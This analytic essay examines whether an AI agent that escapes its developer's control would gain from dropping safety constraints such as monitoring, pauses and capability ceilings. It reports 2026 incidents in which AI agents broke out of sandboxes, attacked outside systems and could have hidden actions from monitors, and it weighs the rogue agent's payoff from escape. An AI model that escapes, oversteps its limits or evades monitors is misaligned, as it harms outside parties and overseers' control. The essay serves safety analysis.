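# Whether safety constraints on AI development leave an advantage for a rogue self-improving agent

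## What is the claim that a self-improving agent would have nothing to gain?

Recursive improvement is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, which then take over more of the development. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and for most of that time they imagined a single machine that rewrites itself and leaves everyone behind. The engineer K. Eric Drexler rejected this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that once AI systems do AI research openly and under their developers' direction, a single self-improving agent has little to add, because the developers can already use the same technology to do whatever the agent could.

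If he is right, there is much less reason for one of the oldest fears in the field. A rogue agent, meaning an AI system that acts outside the authority of the people responsible for it, would have to make faster progress than developers who have the same tools and, very probably, far more computers. But developers slow their own research for the sake of safety. They monitor their systems, hold some work back for review and rule out some methods. A rogue agent could skip all of this, which leaves the question of how much it would gain.

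### One machine that rewrites itself

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1966. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also recognized that the machine might not be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

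Good's reasoning leaves open whether the designing happens inside one machine or across thousands of programs in a company's data centres, with people looking at the results. The difference determines who holds the improvements. If one machine improves itself in private, it alone has each improvement, and the gap between it and everyone else can grow quickly. Later writers mostly worked on this case, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored it at length in a 2014 book. Drexler calls the machine an "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). A plainer name is a self-improving agent, meaning a single AI system that pursues its own goals and redesigns itself or builds its successors.

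### Many systems in place of one

Drexler, who wrote his report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, began with how people build AI. Research and development consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for good network architectures and designing chips. None of these tasks needs a system that is good at everything. By 2017 researchers had already automated parts of this work by using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, to find better architectures and better procedures for adjusting a network during training, though people still had to define the space in which the program searched.

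Suppose that advances in AI will gradually let machines do every task that people now do. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that machines cannot yet do, so machines will come to do those too, and each advance will speed up the next. The research effort as a whole then improves without any program rewriting itself. Drexler argues that this is already recursive improvement, with the feedback loop that Good described.

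He called the end state comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or planning a route. In CAIS, general AI capability comes from many task-focused systems, including systems that develop new ones, rather than from one agent. If a client asks for something that no existing system can do, the development systems build one that can. CAIS can include agents, provided they are stable products with bounded jobs, but it does not require a central agent that runs the improvement for its own ends.

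Much of this rests on separating a product from the system that develops it, which is ordinary practice in software. A translation system does not contain the tools that produced it, and each released version can stay fixed while developers work on the next. A self-improving agent would have to combine the product and the development system. Drexler thinks this combination only seems simpler, since "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". The agent's self-improvement must amount to fully automated AI research, and fitting that research into one autonomous system makes the engineering harder.

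### The argument in steps

The case against the self-improving agent runs through several sections of Drexler's report. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. AI research consists of separate tasks, and AI systems can take these over one at a time. None of the tasks calls for an agent with goals of its own.
2. An agent that can improve itself must, by definition, be able to build better AI systems. In the scenarios that people fear, it acquires this skill before it acquires the wider ones it would need to seize control, such as modelling the world and carrying out a workable plan.
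3. Highly capable systems follow less capable ones. By the time the skill is strong, developers have trained and used weaker versions of it, and the natural thing for them to do is to apply it to their own development work.
4. A development pipeline with this skill can build a system for any task on request. Building new systems is itself one of those tasks. The pipeline can therefore supply any service that the agent could supply.
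5. What companies, armies and governments want from AI is the service: the car driven, the theorem proved, the spacecraft designed. Sealing the development process inside an opaque agent makes it riskier and harder to build, and the service is no better for it.
6. So the agent adds little to what the pipeline already provides.

Suppose an AI system finds a training method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A self-improving agent would use the method to train its successor. The developer, which owns that system or a similar one, has every tool the agent has in this case, and can use the method on every product it sells and on the research systems that will look for the next such method.

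The argument is a good one, I think most readers would grant, as far as the order of events goes.

It is hard to see how a system could improve itself without first having a skill that its developer could use. The argument is weaker on whether developers would use that skill. Drexler shows that they could use it in the pipeline and finds it natural that they would, but whether they do, and whether they use all of it, depends on the rules they work under.

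The claim that the pipeline can supply any service also depends on a definition. Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, so anyone who expects an agent to offer services beyond CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance as infeasible. That is reasonable for the finished model, but an actual pipeline in a given year may be far from comprehensive, and some of the gaps may be deliberate.

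Critics have also objected, as Drexler acknowledges, that building AI out of many specialised systems could be expensive. That dispute is about design and doesn't settle whether a rogue agent would have an advantage. If one large general model does research better than a hundred specialised ones, a developer can train the large model and use it under supervision, so the agent would still need some other source of advantage.

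### How much Drexler claims

"Nothing to gain" is the strong form of the claim, and it would be false if an agent could do even one useful thing that the pipeline could not. Drexler usually makes a weaker claim that allows for some gain. He writes that the incentives to build risky self-transforming agents "appear to be remarkably small", and that in a world with comprehensive services such agents have "relatively low marginal instrumental value".

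He is not perfectly consistent about this. In the abstract he writes, without qualification, that strongly self-modifying agents "lose their instrumental value", and elsewhere he denies that packing research into an agent brings any compensating advantage in performance. The strong form of the claim therefore has a basis in his text. The weaker form is still the one worth testing, because small counterexamples don't refute it and because it makes the dispute about how much a rogue agent gains from its freedom, where a one per cent gain poses a different problem from a doubling of speed.

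Drexler also accepts that someone may build a dangerous agent. Systems that can produce AI at a superintelligent level could presumably produce a self-improving agent too, so comprehensive services would make one easier to build. Many people want to build a general artificial mind, and he expects them to succeed "unless actively prevented". He counts building unaligned agents among the services that the model covers. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he worries that coupled services might start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

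These concessions limit what the incentive argument can do. Drexler mostly asks whether people have a good reason to build a self-improving agent, and a weak reason across the whole economy does not stop one enthusiast. Once a rogue agent exists, it hardly matters that its maker got poor value. What matters then is whether the agent can improve AI faster than the pipeline it left behind, or at least fast enough to catch up from a smaller start. Steps 2 to 4 bear on that question if one reads them as claims about capability: the agent's skill at building AI is a skill that the pipeline already has. (Drexler has a further argument, that a well-prepared world could contain such an agent even if it were very capable.)

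### The alignment tax and the objection

The objection uses the idea of an alignment tax, which comes from the study of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. An alignment tax is the capability, speed or money that someone gives up to keep an AI system or its development safe. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. Yudkowsky wrote in the title of a 2017 piece that aligning an AGI "adds significant development time". The piece is on the reading list in *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

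The "tax" covers more than money. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, another discussion site, lists extra developer time, extra computing power and lower performance alongside the financial cost. According to the EA Forum entry, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get people to accept it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

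In most discussions of the alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up by following safety rules, the worry is that a rival company will skip the rules and get to market first. The objection to Drexler replaces the rival with a rogue agent. A sanctioned pipeline, meaning the automated AI research and development that a developer runs openly and under its own safety rules, gets less out of its technology than it could. An agent that drops the rules could gain whatever the pipeline leaves unused.

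Drexler anticipated part of this, arguing that human oversight need not slow basic research. But oversight is only one safety measure. A developer that refuses to train systems beyond a certain level, or to use a promising method because nobody can check the result, gives something up even if its reviewers work instantly.

### How far AI research is automated in 2026

The automated pipeline was mostly a forecast in 2019, but much of it existed by 2026. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, performs.

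The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* split the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. In Anthropic's version, as Raj describes it in *AI is now building AI*, level 0 means no AI involvement and level 5 means AI does the work with no human in the loop. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

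Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. Anthropic says Claude does not yet operate fully autonomously in any area it measured, so by subtraction roughly two-thirds of the work is still collaboration under close direction. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges problems with these figures, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI systems produced.

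The share of tasks that AI does is also different from the gain in speed. A lab could automate a quarter of its work and move no faster if the remaining three quarters held up the whole project. The evaluation organisation METR assessed speed directly, with access to Anthropic's internal evidence. The commentator thezvi reports the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR's central estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators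 found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

These developments fit Drexler's order of events fairly well. AI systems are helping to improve AI inside a supervised pipeline, and they began doing so before any system could do the whole job alone. The systems themselves match his account less closely. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, according to Raj, and the one model behind the index can write code, run experiments and take on a task from a short description. A future rogue agent might therefore start out as one of the pipeline's researchers, already trained in the work. Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every action of those 30,000 agents before it takes effect, but an agent that had escaped the company's control would work without one.

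## Why might safety constraints leave a gain for an agent that drops them?

An agent that works without Anthropic's monitor saves whatever the monitor costs in computing power and waiting time, which may be very little. The objection to Drexler applies the same reasoning to every safety rule that a developer follows. It needs four premises:

1. The sanctioned pipeline works under constraints that its developer adopted for safety.
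2. Those constraints make the pipeline worse at improving AI than it would otherwise be.
3. An agent that leaves the pipeline can drop them.
4. The agent keeps enough resources, chiefly computing power, to use what it gains.

If all four hold, the agent gets more research out of each computer than its former developer does, and with enough computers it could pull ahead.

All four claims are empirical, and some are much more certain than others. The constraints plainly exist. Whether they hold back AI development much is disputed, and Drexler thinks that many of them don't hold it back at all. An agent can drop a rule that people enforce from outside, such as a review before each training run, more easily than a limit that training has built into it. For example, a system trained only on chip design would have no knowledge of biology when it escaped. A rogue agent would also have to steal,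 rent or earn its computers, and how many it needs depends on how much the constraints hold back development.

One part of the objection needs no evidence. Adding a rule to a problem can't improve the best available solution. If M is the set of research methods that the technology makes possible, and S is the smaller set that the safety rules allow, then

best result in S ≤ best result in M.

The two sides are equal whenever the best method is allowed, so the inequality doesn't prove that any actual rule puts developers at a disadvantage. It also compares the best possible results, which real developers don't reach. A rule that makes researchers test each system before they build on it may save them months of work on a faulty one, and so make them faster overall.

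Drexler goes further and argues that constraint and performance often go together. When developers optimise a system for a bounded task and penalise its use of computing, the system sheds abilities that the task doesn't need, because training and running them uses computing. An efficient translation program, for example, won't plan a route. Stronger optimisation therefore leaves less room for scheming. He also counts designing an AI system for a given task, with given machines and a short deadline, as a bounded task. On this view, removing the constraints would make a translator more wasteful without making it better.

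This argument is persuasive for constraints that developers would adopt anyway to save resources. But Drexler also suggests that developers can shape a system by choosing how heavily to penalize its use of computing during training, whatever the market price of computing. A developer that sets the penalty too high for the task gives up performance for safety. An agent gains nothing by dropping a constraint if a developer with no interest in safety would also adopt it.

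### Whose gain?

"Nothing to gain" can mean that developers have little reason to build a self-improving agent, which is mainly what Drexler argues. It can also mean that an existing agent would gain nothing, by the standard of its own goals, by leaving the pipeline. The objection is about the agent, which could still have a great deal to gain even if Drexler is right about developers.

Suppose the pipeline produces 100 units of research a year and spends all of it on what customers ask for. A rogue agent with a few stolen computers could produce 2. Customers have no reason to use the agent instead. But if the agent has a goal that no customer asks for, such as keeping as many copies of itself running as possible, the pipeline contributes nothing to that goal. The agent is then better off with its own 2 units, even if it gets less research out of each computer than the pipeline it left.

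An agent could therefore have a reason to leave even if safety constraints did not slow development. The constraints affect how fast it can improve after leaving, and so whether its 2 units remain small compared with the pipeline's 100.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to put these considerations together, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He compares an AI system's best rogue option with its best option that doesn't involve going rogue. The rogue option may succeed or fail. Success brings a pay-out, meaning the power that the system ends up with, but the system must first do whatever the path to the pay-out requires. Let p be the chance of success, A the value the system places on the pay-out (Carlsmith calls this ambition), I its dislike of the path (inhibition), F its dislike of failing (failure aversion) and N the value of its best non-rogue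 option (satisfaction). With everything on one scale, a simple version of the comparison is that going rogue is the better choice when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > N.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million. She would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under another name, and she thinks she has a 50% chance of success. Suppose she values the money, in those circumstances, at 60, the wrongdoing at −20 and failure at −100. The expected value of the theft is then 0.5 × (60 − 20) − 0.5 × 100 = −30, so almost any job is better. With a 95% chance of success, it would be 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 100 = 33, and she would need to like her job a fair amount to stay.

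Safety constraints affect several terms in this comparison. If a rule wastes research effort, escaping it raises A, because the same stolen computers produce more without it. A rule that blocks something the agent values at work lowers N. But a monitor that slows research also makes escape harder, which lowers p. So a developer that removed its monitor to reduce what a rogue agent could gain might well make escape more attractive.

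The agent's time horizon also matters. Carlsmith points out that an AI system has to care about consequences far enough ahead to acquire power and then use it. One with a coding task due in ten minutes may have no time to benefit from hacked computers. Research takes time to produce benefits, so a better research method is of little use to an agent with a short horizon. It is also of little use to an agent that could already take over the world easily. The gain from dropping safety constraints therefore matters most to agents that are patient enough to wait for research results but too weak to take over immediately.

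### What the early critics said

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo accepted much of Drexler's CAIS model and was broadly sympathetic to its claim that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But in *Comments on CAIS* he doubted that the arrangement would last. CAIS depends on each service doing a specific, known task. Ngo argued that if people must specify what each module does, or even just understand it, the result will be very uncompetitive with a system that learns its own structure, because people aren't clever enough to know how the best cognitive structures work.

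His example was writing the post, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. He couldn't see how CAIS would split the understanding of an idea between several services, or how a service that understood the idea would work with one that wrote the essay. He predicted that unified agents, once built, would eventually overtake the services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would be "optimising harder for self-improvement".

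When pressed on that last point in the comments, Ngo replied that services pursue self-improvement only as far as people instruct them to, and that "humans are cautious and slow". He also thought strongly constrained modules were unlikely to be anywhere near the best architecture for self-improvement, even if they were quicker to build at first. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed about the caution but didn't think the effect was huge. He wrote that people are confident current AI development isn't dangerous, so they aren't cautious and slow about it, and that they could feel the same about the basic building blocks of a services economy. He saw no strong arguments either way about architecture.

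Shah's answer has only partly held up. Anthropic now uses AI for AI research on a very large scale, but it also monitors every action its agents take, so it can't be treating the work as harmless.

In a LessWrong summary of Drexler's report, Shah raised his own doubt about modular systems. He thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training beats a structured approach wherever developers can manage it. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system at once on the final result instead of designing separate parts and joining them. This had already worked better in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. Shah expected services to come first, since structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

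In an email that Shah excerpted, Drexler said the intuition that agents are more integrated, flexible or efficient than comparable services was wrong. He argued, as in his report, that an agent only looks simple because its machinery is hidden. Shah then restated his position as two predictions. The first was that well-integrated, opaque systems will gradually replace modular ones as computing power, data and model capacity grow. The second was that these integrated systems will probably still be specialised for bounded tasks, and so won't search broadly for long-term plans.

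That restatement matters for the objection because it distinguishes an integrated system from an agent with its own goals. Developers can use end-to-end training too, so a rogue agent gains from it only if developers keep their systems modular for safety after end-to-end training has become the better choice in other respects.

Safety constraints might limit how much a developer can train services together, leaving a gain for an agent that drops the constraints. A commenter called jvmncs described a language model that serves several other services, such as a keyboard's autocorrect and a translation program. The services stay separate, but each passes its errors back to the shared model, so the whole system trains together. Shah broadly agreed, but said the shared model's internal representation would become more specialised to the services and harder for people to interpret. A developer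 that wanted to keep it interpretable would have to give up some of the joint training, which is a clear example of an alignment tax.

Wei Dai, who also commented on the summary, described a cruder way to drop a constraint. Developers might optimise a strategic planning service to produce plans that people can read. Somebody in a hurry to build an agent could remove that requirement, have the service write plans for machines instead, and connect it to a program that carries them out over the internet without anyone having to read them. Shah thought this system would be markedly different from Drexler's idea of an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained it as a whole towards a long-term goal. He conceded that the difference didn't clearly solve any major problem.

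In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues against the proposal that AI systems should only give people information and leave all action to them. Part of his case is about speed and uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As one part of a process gets faster, the parts that stay slow take up a growing share of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, better software can never make the program more than twice as fast. In general, if people take up a share h of the present time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h, so a share of one tenth allows at most a tenfold gain.

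Involving a human can introduce mistakes as well as delays. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked between moves the program suggested. By around 2007, he writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

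The rest of his case is about learning. A system that chooses its actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and how to design a neural network. In experimental design, Gwern notes, a researcher who picks each sample in the light of the earlier ones can do 50 per cent better, or more, than one who divides the samples evenly in advance. He also gives a short general proof. An agent can always decide to do nothing except answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it will beat the tool whenever action helps. (He adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act, and a long enough horizon for exploration to pay.)

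The proof has the same form and the same gap as the inequality between S and M. Drexler's services include agents and automated searches for better network designs, so a pipeline already has most of the learning advantages that Gwern lists, though it may forbid action without approval. In any case, a rogue agent's options aren't a superset of the pipeline's. It gains the forbidden methods but loses others, including everything that needs the developer's data centres.

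### What each of Drexler's constraints would yield

Drexler lists six ways to constrain an AI system from outside, without understanding its internal workings. He leaves it to the AI community to decide, from experience, which to apply and how strictly. They are a good test of the objection because he chose them to be compatible with high performance.

| Constraint | What the developer does | What an agent might gain by dropping it |
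|---|---|---|
| Metered knowledge | Controls what information reaches the system | Papers, code and results that bear on its research |
| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to copy a larger one, which limits how much it holds | The larger model's abilities, at a higher running cost |
| Controlled retention | Returns the system to a saved state, so that it doesn't accumulate memories | Lessons carried from one task to the next |
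| Focused curricula | Trains the system on material for one kind of task | Skills that carry over between fields |
| Composition of specialists | Joins several narrow systems to do complex work | The benefits of training the whole together |
| Optimisation as a constraint | Penalises computing and unwanted effects during training | Little, unless the penalties exceed the real costs |

How much an agent gains from knowledge its developer withheld depends on what that knowledge is. A system that can't read other teams' results will repeat their failed experiments, and an agent that could read them would save that work. But a chip-design system will design chips just as well without knowing how the company monitors its agents. Learning that would help an agent escape, but it wouldn't improve the agent's research.

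Distillation might be more useful to the rogue agent than to the developer. Companies distil models largely because small ones are cheaper to run, and an agent with few computers has more reason to use small models. It would probably keep this constraint by choice.

Controlled retention seems to hold a system back more. Much of what a researcher knows comes from failed attempts, and a system that returns to the same saved state after every task can't build on its own. The developer can recover part of the loss by keeping records, or by training the next version on the experience of many copies at once. An agent that remembers everything also keeps what the records leave out, and can use it without waiting for the next version. But it learns only from its own experience, or that of a few copies, while the developer can draw on the experience of thousands.

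A rogue agent may gain little by dropping focused curricula, because developers have largely abandoned that constraint themselves. Claude is already a general model, so a rogue copy would be too. Ngo's and Shah's criticisms apply to composition, where the agent could gain a lot if developers insist on separate, readable parts while joint training works much better.

None of the six constraints requires anyone to stop work, wait for approval or refrain from building a more capable system. Developers also use constraints that do, and the losses from those follow a quite different pattern.

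### Four forms of cost

Some safety constraints take up a fixed share of a developer's research input. If a developer uses a tenth of its computing power for monitoring, nine tenths are left for research, and an agent that skips the monitoring gets about 11 per cent more research from the same machines. Several of Drexler's constraints probably work this way, including withholding earlier results from a system, which makes it repeat experiments. The gain is proportional to the computing power the agent has, so an agent with a hundredth of the developer's machines would still be far behind.

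A one-time delay, by contrast, doesn't slow later work. A developer that holds back one training run for a month ends up about a month behind where it would have been. How much capability that month represents depends on how fast the field is moving. Recurring delays act more like a proportional slowdown. If every three-month training run needs a one-month review first, reviews take up a quarter of the calendar. If AI then cuts the run to one month while the review still takes a month, the share rises to half, even though nobody has made the review stricter. This is another example of Amdahl's law.

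If a developer's pipeline stops at a fixed ceiling of capability, a rogue agent that keeps improving can eventually pass it while the ceiling stays in place, even if the pipeline is much larger. Suppose the ceiling is 100 on some scale and the agent starts at 20. The agent would reach the ceiling in two years if it gained 40 points a year, and in sixteen years if it gained only 5. Having a thousand times as many computers wouldn't keep the developer ahead unless it used them to go past the ceiling. The agent might still fail, because some training runs may need more hardware than it can ever assemble. The developer might also lift the ceiling if it learned that it had a rival.

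The last form is an excluded method, a way of building or training AI that the developer rules out although it might work better. Joint training that leaves a system unreadable would be an example if a developer banned it for that reason. How much a ban slows research depends on the method, and it may not slow it at all. Banning a method that would give a one-off 20 per cent increase in research productivity has the same effect as a constraint that cuts research output by about 17 per cent. A method that makes each advance bring the next one sooner raises the growth rate, and an agent that kept a higher growth rate for long enough would overcome any head start.

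The developer may not know whether a banned method is better than the permitted ones, since finding out would mean trying it. The rogue agent wouldn't know either. It would have to use computing power to test methods that might turn out to be worse, and a small agent doesn't have enough for many failed experiments.

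## How much does human oversight slow AI research?

Drexler concluded in his report that human oversight need not slow basic research at all. He was addressing the worry that people work slowly compared with AI systems, which makes oversight seem like the constraint a rogue agent would gain most by dropping. For example, an AI system might finish a change to a training program on Friday evening and then wait until Monday for somebody to approve it.

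### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler distinguished three ways people can be involved in research. Participation means acting inside the research loop, the cycle of proposing a change, testing it and building on the result. People participate if they write the code for an experiment or if the experiment needs their approval. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. For example, people might try out new components in a product and report how well they work, which helps direct the research systems' effort. Monitoring means watching where information flows, where resources go and what the finished components can do, so that people can intervene if something looks dangerous.

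Human participation can delay research because the next step has to wait for a person. Guidance and monitoring happen alongside the research, so nothing has to wait for them. A developer in a hurry can therefore replace all human participation with machines while its staff still decide what the research is for and watch for danger. Drexler was answering the fear that competition would push companies to give up human involvement, and safety with it, for speed. In a later section he calls the safety requirements for overseeing basic research "minimal".

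Drexler's conclusion depends on two claims. The first is that basic research need not affect the outside world. Drexler counts algorithms, training methods and research tools as basic technology. He treats the products people build with them as applications, which are developed outside the loop. A new training algorithm does no harm while it stays in the laboratory, so people can examine it after the machines have finished it instead of at every step.

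The other claim, which Drexler doesn't state outright, is that monitoring rarely has to stop the work. Monitoring protects people by letting them intervene, which often means stopping something. If a monitor gave its operators good reason to halt the research every afternoon, it would cause as much delay as a reviewer inside the loop. Drexler didn't discuss the details of misbehaviour and intervention because he expected later experience to settle them, and developers gained some of that experience in 2026.

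### Research that reached the outside world

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its AI agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An independent investigation by METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had intended them to stay in the sandbox.

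A defender of Drexler could reply that hacking tests are closer to application development than to basic research, because they measure what a model could do in the world. But training is central to AI research, and in September another OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during training, from an environment that the company had meant to keep offline.

Drexler's separation was easier to believe in 2019, when basic research mostly produced components that did nothing until somebody put them into an application. Now it often produces general models that can write and run code. Developers let these models act during both training and testing, so the research itself includes behaviour that could do harm.

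Still, Drexler only claimed that research *need* not touch the world, and OpenAI's response to the incidents supports him. The company cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. It says live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It built an "offline world" of saved web material instead, where agents can practise browsing and using applications. The policy was still in force in November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training without live internet as the responsible approach.

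Keeping research systems isolated from the outside world takes constant effort. OpenAI had teams of its agents look for ways out. It had kept a few connections after July for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers used to isolate programs, and found ways to pass messages to agents they were not supposed to contact. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded the tests had found no easy way to get online that its monitors would have missed. That conclusion does not rule out routes that are difficult or that the monitors would notice.

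OpenAI has since reserved what it calls substantial computing power to continue these tests, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This computing isn't available for other research, which slows in proportion to the amount reserved. A rogue agent could use that computing for research instead, and could let its successors learn on the live internet. It is unclear how much more they would learn there than from a good saved copy.

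### When monitoring stops the work

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after July resembles what Drexler envisioned. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The most serious alerts go to staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

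Under this rule, an alarm that staff clear in time takes their attention but doesn't delay the research. The delay depends on how many alarms they can't clear and how long each pause lasts. Suppose one such alarm a week stops a training run for six hours. The run loses six of the week's 168 hours, or about 3.6 per cent. With one alarm a month, it would lose less than 1 per cent.

The monitors also need computing power. OpenAI estimates that they use roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference they monitor, which is the computing a model uses when it runs. If monitored inference took up half of a lab's research computing, the monitors would take up another tenth, and an agent without them could do about 11 per cent more research on the same machines. The one-half share is only an assumption, and OpenAI says the overhead varies a great deal between kinds of work.

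Anthropic's monitor is inside the loop because it checks each agent's actions before they take effect. Drexler discussed delays from human participation, but an automated check can also delay work, because the agent has to wait for the result. Each wait is presumably short, since no person is involved, and the monitor can prevent a harmful action, whereas OpenAI's staff may only learn of one afterwards. How much oversight slows research depends on whether the next step has to wait, and for how long, so a fast automated check inside the loop may cause less delay than a person outside it who repeatedly has to stop the work.

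Better-behaved models should set off fewer alarms. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong, and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra, a newer and more capable model, never did.

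If Astra behaves as well in training, monitoring it will seldom interrupt the research. But a model could also pass such a test by recognising it as a test. OpenAI's safety guidelines recommend tracking whether models can tell when they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

In the published record for 2026, missing or faulty safeguards caused more delay than false alarms did. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which a model used tools. Based on later testing, the company says the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, OpenAI saved some computing by leaving those safeguards off but lost weeks of research as a result.

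That is OpenAI's own assessment, and outside reviewers found further gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

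### What the pauses cost

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided project by project what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI says the large run restarted on 28 August, though the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

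The September escape led to another pause, in which OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. It resumed both on 1 October.

Anthropic at first suggested that it wouldn't need a similar pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 19 August 2026) reported the company's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

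To see what a pause costs in capability, one needs a rate of progress. Let capability double every D days, and suppose that all progress stops for d days. Without the stop, capability would be higher by a factor of

2^(d/D).

If capability doubles every four months, D is about 122 days. For a 14-day stop, 2^(14/122) is about 1.08, so the developer's capability would have been about 8 per cent higher without the stop. The table also includes OpenAI's September pause and an extreme case in which all of OpenAI's progress stopped from 20 July to 28 August. On 20 July the company concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and on 28 August the large run restarted.

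| Period without progress | Days | Lead forgone if capability doubles every 4 months | Lead forgone if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | 14 | 8% | 4% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 | 6% | 3% |
| 20 July to 28 August, as if everything had stopped | 39 | 25% | 12% |

These figures are upper bounds on the time lost to the stoppages, because only part of the work stopped. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and product work continued in August. If the paused work accounted for a third of OpenAI's progress, a 14-day pause lost the equivalent of less than five full days, or under 3 per cent. The 39-day figure especially favours the objection, because it counts a hold on one large run as a halt to all of the company's work.

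The bounds leave out the rebuilding of the research systems, which continued after work resumed. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing the company used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineers' time and the research they would otherwise have done.

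How often developers have to pause matters more than how long any one pause lasts. OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI lost 25 days every year, the affected research would lose about 7 per cent of its time. But both pauses fell within the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October, and if pauses continued at that rate, the affected research would lose about a third of its time. Two pauses are too few to tell which rate is closer to the future one. OpenAI may have paused unusually often that summer while it repaired old weaknesses, or more capable models may keep finding new ones.

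### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more regular form of oversight, in which a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally the document would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

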